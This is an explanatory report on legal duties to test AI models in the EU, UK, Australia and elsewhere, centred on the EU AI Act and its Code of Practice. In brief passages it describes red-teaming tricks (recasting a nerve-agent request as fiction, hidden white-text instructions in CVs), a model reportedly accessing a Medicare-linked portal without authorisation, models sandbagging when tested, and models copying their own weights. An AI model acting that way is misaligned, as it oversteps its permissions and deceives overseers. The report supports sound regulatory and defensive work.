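# Mandatory safety and security testing of AI: what the law requires of developers in the EU, the UK, Australia, Canada and beyond

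## What a testing duty is and where one exists

AI developers test their models before release to find out, for instance, whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into computers. In most places, the developer decides which tests to run and what to do about the results. Some governments have begun to limit this choice by imposing a testing duty, which is a legal obligation to test an AI model or system or to let someone else test it. The duty usually falls on the developer, who builds the model or system and makes it available (EU law says "provider"). It can also apply to deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work.

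As of 5 December 2026, the European Union and China have testing duties in force. South Korea has a duty in force to assess and reduce the risks of very large models, which is similar to a testing duty but allows more choice of method. Australia has announced a duty. In the United Kingdom and the United States, government testing depends on developers agreeing to it, though a bill near the end of its passage through Parliament could change this in the UK. Canada has no duty in force.

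| Jurisdiction | Legal status on 5 December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since 2 August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models, enforceable since 2 August 2026; duties for high-risk systems have a separate timetable | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; providers of high-risk AI systems |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary; a bill with a power over AI is not yet law | Developers that agree to give access |
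| Australia | Announced on 10 November 2026, with no date for a bill | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Canada | No duty in force; a general AI bill failed, and a bill on chatbots is not yet law | No developer at present |
| United States | No federal duty; federal testing is voluntary, and state laws centre on disclosure | Developers that sign agreements; large frontier developers under the state laws |
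| China | In force since August 2023, as an assessment before launch | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion |
| South Korea | In force since January 2026, as a duty to assess and reduce risk | Developers of models above a compute threshold |

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though the exact definition varies by law. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The act classes a system as "high-risk" if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, or is a safety component of a regulated product.

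### Kinds of test

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might set a model two hundred hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and record how many it solves without help. The score is evidence of what the model can do under the conditions of the test, and the same model may score higher with better tools or a more patient evaluator.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is an attempt to make a model or system fail or misbehave. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester may rephrase the request as a scene in a novel, or split it into harmless-looking pieces, until the chatbot answers or the tester runs out of ideas. The tester usually produces a list of weaknesses for the developer to fix.

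Tests of robustness and cybersecurity are older than the current generation of AI. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or altered. For example, a tester might put tape on a road sign and check whether a car's vision system still recognises the sign. To test cybersecurity, the tester might try to copy the vision model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from the server that holds them.

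Conformity assessment, a procedure from product law, is how a manufacturer shows before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would collect its accuracy tests and technical documents and check them against the rules. For some products, an outside body must also check them. Testing provides part of the evidence, and much of the rest is documentation.

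Governments also test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with more than 100 technical specialists. On 12 October 2026, the UK's minister for AI confirmed in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Under the Australian Government's plan, *Keep Australians safe*, the country's AI Safety Institute is to monitor and test emerging capabilities and report its findings to ministers and regulators. Neither institute's role by itself obliges a developer to hand over a model.

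All of these methods can serve safety or security. Safety testing checks whether a model or system can cause harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Security testing checks whether someone can attack, manipulate or steal the model or system, or break into the infrastructure that holds it. One event can involve both. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. A test at OpenAI that exposed this behaviour beforehand would have been a safety test of the model, while an attempted break-in by the portal's own staff would have been a security test of the portal.

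Official names don't reliably show whether a government is concerned with safety or security. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the institute still studies how models might cause harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found both concerns in American state bills even as the word "safety" became less common in the names of institutes and summits.

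### The questions that define a testing duty

Two laws can both require "testing" and have little else in common. The differences come out in the answers to seven questions.

1. Whom does the law bind? Most frontier laws bind only the developer. California's S.B. 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further: as CSIS notes, it placed obligations on companies that supply computing power and even on auditors.

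2. What triggers the duty? The trigger may be the amount of computation that went into a model, the developer's revenue, a sensitive use, the launch of a public service, or a regulator's decision to designate a particular model. Some triggers are still vague. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the Australian government means by frontier AI companies the developers of "the most technologically advanced models", a definition that no company could yet apply to itself with confidence.

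3. Who does the testing? It may be the developer, a private evaluator or a government body. Testing by people outside the developer, or independent evaluation, is the most disputed element in the American bills. CSIS traces how a requirement for it appeared in the first version of New York's RAISE Act and in a July 2025 draft of California's S.B. 53, and how legislators then took it out of both. Californian developers need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

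4. When must the test take place? A law may require a test before release, at fixed intervals, or after a significant change to the model. A rule tied to release misses models that a company already uses internally, and a single test before launch gives no information about later versions.

5. What is the standard? Legislators can point to a technical standard, to the "state of the art", or to the developer's own written policy. Under the last of these, which is California's approach, a company that promises a great deal carries a heavier duty than a rival that promises little.

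6. Who sees the results? They may stay in the developer's files, go to a regulator in confidence, or reach the public in a summary. Full publication is rare, partly because a detailed account of how testers broke a model is also a manual for breaking it.

7. What follows from a bad result? The developer may be free to release the model anyway, may have to reduce the risk first, or may need a regulator's permission. The distance between these options is large. In 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a process that would let future models out only once "proven safe". The executive order that followed in June, CSIS reports, created only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access.

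The last question matters most to a developer about to release a finished model. A law can require rigorous tests but leave the release decision to the developer, or it can let a regulator stop a release while setting almost no rules for how to test.

### Duties that resemble testing

Much of what news reports call mandatory testing is some other obligation. CSIS compared nine frameworks (six American state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a set of company commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic) and found four measures in all of them: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce those risks. A developer could do all four without running a test that an outsider would recognise as adequate.

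The duty most similar to a testing duty is a duty to assess risk. Risk assessment means judging how likely and how severe a harm is, using inputs such as test results, expert opinion and comparison with earlier models. A developer with a duty to assess risk might conclude that a new model is similar enough to the last one to need no new tests, whereas a strict testing duty would require it to run them anyway.

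A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. A law that requires the developer to follow its own framework can indirectly create a testing duty, because if the developer commits to certain tests in its framework, skipping them is a breach. The duty is binding, but the developer chose its terms and can usually revise them.

Audits can also be mistaken for testing. From 1 January 2028, Illinois's S.B. 315 will require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they wrote, published and followed their framework. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a developer that followed its framework could pass with a dangerous model. CSIS nonetheless counts the law among the measures that make third-party evaluation a hard obligation.

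A duty to report incidents applies after something has gone wrong. Under the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, regulated organisations would have to give an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). These reports may show regulators what future tests should cover, but the duty to report does not require anyone to test beforehand.

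Governments often bundle these obligations, as Australia's proposal does. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists risk assessments, security controls during development and deployment, third-party model evaluation, incident reports and continuing disclosures about safety frameworks. Only the evaluation is plainly a testing duty. According to Xinhua, the companies would have to "allow" independent evaluation, which means someone else would do the testing but leaves open who that would be and who would pay.

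### From voluntary to enforced

Testing arrangements differ in legal force, and a duty can stay at the same level for years. Voluntary testing is the lowest level. American developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have their models evaluated before release. The British arrangement also depends on goodwill, which takes effort to maintain. Narayan described weeks of talks with developers and the US government, at a royal gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release.

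An announcement is one step closer to a legal duty, but it binds nobody. When The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) repeated the prime minister's word "mandatory", no developer in Australia had a new obligation. EconoTimes noted that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation.

The British government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter gives 7 December as the date for the Lords to take the bill up again. Smith (2026), in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the AI clause as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require developers to test their models,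 including foreign developers whose models a British energy company or data centre uses. According to Telecompaper, the government's stated purpose is the narrower one of understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing their recurrence. Even on Smith's reading, developers would have a duty to test only once the power to require tests was used. Telecompaper expects secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry before then.

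A law can take effect some time after it is enacted. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even when a law is in force, the regulator may not yet have the power to enforce it. The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce them until a year later. A developer that ignored the duties during that year was breaking the law, but the office could not fine it. The final stage is enforcement, when a regulator demands documents, orders a change or imposes a penalty.

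### Compute thresholds

Many frontier AI laws use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover. A duty applies when the total computation used to train a model exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. CSIS makes the common mistake of defining the unit as operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Even a slow computer can pass a legal threshold if it runs for long enough.

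The usual estimate needs only two facts about a model. One is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The other is the number of tokens in its training data, a token being a word or a fragment of a word:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

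Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is well above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. Its developer would fall under the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, unless the AI Office granted an exemption, but the model would not by itself bring the developer under either state law. With the same number of parameters, the model would reach 10^26 if trained on about 42 trillion tokens and would drop below 10^25 if trained on fewer than about 4.2 trillion.

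The formula is a rough guide. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these the formula should include only the active parameters. It leaves out computation outside the main training run, such as later fine-tuning, so a developer close to a threshold needs its own records and the law's counting rules.

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training starts and a regulator can check it against hardware records. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Better data and methods let developers get more from the same computation, so a fixed threshold will miss some models that are as capable as those it once caught. The EU partly addresses this by letting regulators designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The American state laws also limit most of their obligations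 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which largely exempts smaller companies whatever the size of their models.

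## European Union: tests for the most capable general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for systemic risk and to reduce the risks they find. As Baker McKenzie noted in *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025), the duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. The European Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. As of 5 December 2026, it had not announced any formal enforcement step against a developer.

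The act specifies the kinds of test a developer must run, but not what counts as passing or who does the testing. Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Developers that don't sign it must still comply with the act and show the Commission how they do so.

### How a model comes under the duty

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, so the Commission doesn't have to prove them model by model. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

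The count includes the computation spent on generating synthetic data and on fine-tuning as well as the main training run, according to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data and 10^24 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The model is therefore over the threshold, even though its main run alone is not.

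Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model before training ends.

With its notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. This could plausibly apply to a model that is much less capable than its rivals because its expensive training run went badly. The developer must substantiate the argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model keeps its classification.

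The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII (reproduced by Springlex), include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used for training, which can be indicated by training cost, duration or energy use. They also include the model's benchmark results and its reach. The act presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

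The testing duty in Article 55 applies to any developer that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever the developer has its headquarters. It has no exception for open-source models. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not if their model poses systemic risk. Testing before release matters more for these developers than for others, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

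Article 111 gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and Council (2026), left that deadline unchanged, although it postponed the duties for high-risk systems and amended other parts of Article 111. Developers replace their leading models so often that many of the older ones may be out of use by then.

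### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 imposes four duties on the developer. It must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it.

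Because evaluations must be "state of the art", the duty becomes stricter over time. A set of hacking exercises that separated strong models from weak ones in 2025 is of little use once every new model solves all of them, and a developer that kept using it would struggle to justify doing so. The phrase is also open to dispute, because evaluators disagree about which tests are best and many protocols are still new.

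Article 55 explicitly requires developers to test for safety. For security, it requires adequate protection but doesn't mention tests. A developer can choose its method, but it could hardly show that its protection is adequate without ever having tried to break it.

Under Article 55, the strongest way to demonstrate compliance is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with whatever the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice, which gives weaker protection. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council stated that the codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the code faithfully may therefore still have to answer the Commission's doubts about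 whether it has met Article 55.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it over the preceding year with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Baker McKenzie reports that the Commission confirmed its approval on 1 August. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover general-purpose models generally. The third, Safety and Security, covers only models with systemic risk and sets out a procedure for meeting the brief requirements of Article 55.

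A signatory must always assess four risks, which Kodama and Chen (2026) list in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation, such as strategic attempts to distort what large numbers of people believe or do

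The signatory must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it describes scenarios in which the harm could come about, so that the tests can measure something specific.

The work is spread over the model's life:

| Point in the model's life | What a signatory does |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Completes its safety framework, which it then sends to the AI Office |
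| During development | Runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example after a set amount of training computation |
| Before release | Carries out the full assessment, brings in external evaluators where the Code requires them, and decides whether the risks are acceptable |
| At release | Sends the AI Office a report on the model |
| After release | Monitors the model, reports serious incidents and updates the report, at least every six months for its most capable models |

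**Drawing out capabilities.** Because a model's score depends partly on the evaluator's effort, the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. Evaluators may have to write better prompts, fine-tune the model for the task, connect it to tools or let it compute for longer on each problem. Their effort should match what a realistic attacker could manage. For example, typing a few questions into a chat window would not be enough if the scenario involves a criminal group with skilled programmers. Evaluators must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance that it deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test.

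According to Kodama and Chen's summary, the Code expects evaluators to have, where the assessment calls for it, sufficient computing power and engineering support, documentation such as earlier test results, and at least 20 business days with the model before release. Access may extend to the model's internal activity and written reasoning, and to a version with few of its safeguards. Testing that version matters because a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked on that occasion, not what the model could do if someone later removed or bypassed it.

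**The decision to release.** A signatory defines levels of risk in its framework and explains which it considers acceptable. For at least some risks, the levels must refer to what the model can do. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen needs much stronger safeguards than one that can only summarise textbooks. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold the model.

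The report to the AI Office describes the model's architecture, capabilities and intended use, how the developer identified and analysed each risk, the test results, and the safety and security measures in place. It also explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must include random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations, so that the AI Office can check whether the summary of a test matches what the model wrote. The developer also attaches the external evaluators' reports, or explains why there are none. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at release. The public sees at most a summary, which the developer has to publish only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

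Under the Code, the developer decides whether to release the model. The AI Office doesn't approve the report before the model goes on sale, but can review it afterwards.

**External evaluators.** Under the Code, qualified outsiders evaluate the model by default, in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks the developer has already assessed or knows well enough. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. An updated version that is faster and cheaper but no more capable might qualify. The second exception is for a developer that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint one. The developer may go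 ahead, but must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

**Security.** Each signatory must state which attackers it intends to keep out. According to Kodama and Chen, these must include at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, and the Code counts a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company as an insider. The suggested measures include regular attempts to break into the developer's own networks and facilities, which is security testing in the strict sense. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

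The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period for a death is presumably longer than the first two because it takes time to work out whether a model contributed to it.

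### Who signed and what the others must show

More than 25 companies have signed, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. Many of the rest are small firms with no model near the threshold, so the Safety and Security chapter affects only some signatories in practice. Kodama and Chen also name Anthropic and xAI, though xAI signed only this chapter, not those on transparency and copyright.

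Meta was the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. A year later, Meta still had not signed.

Article 55 requires a developer in Meta's position to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission explained what it expects in guidelines. Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes that these are not binding but reflect the Commission's interpretation of the law. In a paragraph that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its measures with those of an approved code and explains how its measures achieve compliance. The Commission also warns that developers outside a code may face more requests for information and for access to their models,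 because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

The Code is therefore the point of comparison even for companies that rejected it. Meta, for example, may use a different method to test for cyber risks, but it would be wise to explain why that method is as good as the Code's.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The act uses "AI Office" and "Commission" for the same regulator, whose powers range from sending a letter to imposing a ban. For example, a developer might report that its new model gives a novice little help in making a biological weapon, and the office might doubt that finding.

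Enforcement would probably begin with talks. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a published answer to a common question. The AI Office held such dialogues in the year before it gained enforcement powers, and it planned to continue and if anything intensify them. It would use formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

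If the developer's answers are vague, the Commission can use Article 91 to request documentation supporting the developer's claims and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. In this example, the office might ask for the complete records of the biology tests, including the runs the report left out.

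The office can then test the model directly. Article 92 allows this when the information from the developer is insufficient to assess compliance, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts.

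Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July and came into force on 10 August, shows how deep such an evaluation can go. Evaluators may get access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and their access may match that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond during the tests. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't learn the test questions and train a later model on them.

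Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission has to consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, though such contracts don't automatically disqualify them. This could be awkward because the firms with the most experience of testing frontier models have often gained it by working for the companies that build them.

If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. A developer may instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

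Article 93 gives the Commission a general power to demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55, which requires the tests. If a developer has skipped its tests, the Commission can fine it or act against the model, but Article 93 does not explicitly let the Commission order the missing tests.

In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows this where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, based on an initial finding that the developer has broken the law. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, which is the closest the EU's rules come to a power to stop a frontier release. However, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the act do not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue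 in court that the Commission has given itself a power that the act did not.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and rises to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the act's rules, withheld information, gave misleading answers, ignored a measure under Article 93, or refused access to a model.

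When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments the developer made in a code of practice. The article doesn't specify whether this should lower the fine. Signing the code could count as evidence of good faith, but it also gives the Commission a written promise to compare with what the developer did.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a response of no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to act. Each formal step, such as a request for documents, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in court is added to that limit.

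### Enforcement so far

The Commission's public steps so far have been preparatory. Besides the implementing regulation, it opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) on 31 July, where companies that build products on someone else's model can report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. As of 5 December 2026, it had not announced any fines, orders to restrict or withdraw a model, compulsory evaluations or proceedings under these rules.

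Four months is a short time for a case of this kind. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

The silence is also only weak evidence that nothing is happening. The dialogues with developers take place in private. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the AI Board of fines "as appropriate", and neither that article nor the implementing regulation obliges it to publish them. In the separate rules for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, the European Parliament and Council did require the office to publish its decisions on non-compliance, with the names of the parties. An outsider can't tell whether the office has found no serious breach, has settled some privately or has yet to look closely.

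### Objections to the EU's approach

Critics of the Code can point out that developers largely test themselves. A signatory writes its own framework, decides what level of risk is acceptable, runs most of the tests and judges the results. It also has a strong financial incentive to conclude that it can release the model. Even the exemption from external evaluation for "similarly safe or safer" models depends on the developer's own comparison.

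Defenders reply that self-assessment is only the first layer. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* credits the EU with emphasising several independent verifications rather than relying only on companies' own assessments. The article draws on an interview with Chris Canal, who worked with the EU and British governments on their approaches. Canal is chief executive of the evaluation firm EquiStamp, so he has a commercial interest in outside testing. The Code's exceptions also allow a release that no outsider has tested. A better reply is that the AI Office can now access the model and check developers' claims. Developers know this when they write their reports, and a false claim about a test could cost them hundreds of millions of euros.

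How much that deters developers depends on whether the AI Office has the staff to evaluate their models. That work takes rare skills, for which developers pay very well. Legislators evidently saw the problem, because the Digital Omnibus added a requirement to give the AI Office adequate resources, and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Both leave the amount of funding to the EU's budget process.

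Critics of the compute threshold point out that it can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. A developer can also let a model use more computation when it answers users, which adds nothing to the training total. As computation gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier will cross 10^25 FLOP, and their developers will have to go through the same procedure as developers of the most capable models.

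The act addresses both complaints, at least on paper. The developer of an unremarkable model can argue for an exemption. The Commission can also designate models, and the duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities, so it can apply to a model below the threshold. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces calls computation only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and says the threshold is expected to change with the technology, but the figure in the consolidated text of July 2026 was still 10^25. Below that figure, the developer makes the first judgement about whether its model has high-impact capabilities, even though it would face additional obligations if it decided that the model does.

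Like other rules tied to release, the EU's duty may also fail to cover models that a company uses only internally. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, which accompanies Article 55, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code requires tests during development, but only for models that are due to be released in the EU. A company could also keep its most capable model off the European market, and some companies have released AI products later in Europe than elsewhere.

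## European Union: tests for high-risk systems and digital products

The AI Act also requires providers to test high-risk AI systems, which can be far simpler than the models covered by Article 55. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it runs on a laptop, and its provider will have to test it against preset targets before selling it. This duty is already law but applies only from 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed sensitive use and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

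A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires security testing of hardware and software in general, whether or not they contain AI.

### Which systems are high-risk

For AI in regulated products to count as high-risk under Article 6, EU product law must also require an outside body to assess the product. The AI can be a safety component or the whole product, such as software that calculates radiation doses for cancer patients.

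Annex III lists the specific sensitive uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Examples include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

A provider whose system is on the list can still argue that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The provider must record its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the record. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate them, never qualifies for this exception. This rules out a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs.

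The European Parliament and Council narrowed the product category in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that schedules lifts to save energy would probably not count, but one that decides whether the doors can safely close would count. The legislators also removed machinery from the act's direct testing rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

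### What providers must test

Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, makes testing part of a wider duty to manage risk. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Tests help it choose the right measures for reducing those risks. They must also ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

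The provider can test at any point in development but must do so before the system goes on the market or into use. It must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is what the tester measures, such as the share of qualified applicants that a program overlooks. A threshold is the result the program has to reach. Because AI systems make mistakes, the threshold is usually an acceptable error rate.

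Fixing the metrics and thresholds before testing makes it harder for a provider to run many tests and report only those its system passed. However, the act sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider could choose an easy target. A regulator would then have to argue that the target was not appropriate to the system's purpose.

Article 15 of the European Commission's text requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The robustness rules also cover feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased results after it is sold. For example, a hiring program might learn from employers' choices that already followed its rankings.

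For cybersecurity, Article 15 names several attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component, such as a language model that the provider downloaded
- adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract private information from the system

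Article 9 requires developers to run security tests, because its testing must ensure compliance with all the requirements in the same part of the act, including those in Article 15. Article 15 itself doesn't mention security tests.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is the wording, since a system needs an "appropriate" level of robustness but must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, which could demand much more. The act leaves the measurement of both to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

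### Example: a CV-screening system

Suppose a company with 60 employees sells a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants for office jobs. The company starts with a risk file, which lists what could go wrong and for whom, and derives a test plan from it. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Risk | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The program overlooks qualified women, for example because it marks down career breaks | Compare its shortlists with experienced recruiters' judgements of CVs it has never seen | It shortlists at least 90% of qualified applicants of each sex, with a gap of at most 3 percentage points |
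| It misreads unusual layouts | Present the same 500 CVs in ten layouts | For 99% of CVs, the score moves by at most 2 points out of 100 |
| Applicants hide instructions to the program in white text | Add hidden text to 1,000 CVs | At most one CV rises in the ranking |
| Someone doctors the hiring records from which the program learns | Plant 200 false records that favour one university in a copy of the data | The company's checks find at least 190 of them |

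The first test uses the CVs of 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women. The program shortlists 94% of the men and 90.5% of the women. Both figures exceed 90%, but the gap is 3.5 points, so the program fails. The company finds that career breaks lower the score, changes the program and tests it on new CVs. The program now shortlists 93.5% of the men and 92% of the women, a gap of 1.5 points.

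That looks like a pass, but the sample may have been lucky. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two shares is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of CVs. The margin is about 2.3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as 3.8. With 5,000 CVs from each group and the same shares, the margin would shrink to about 1 point, and the company could be fairly confident that the gap is under 3. The act doesn't require this calculation, but a company that skipped it would have a weak answer if a regulator asked how it knew its program had passed.

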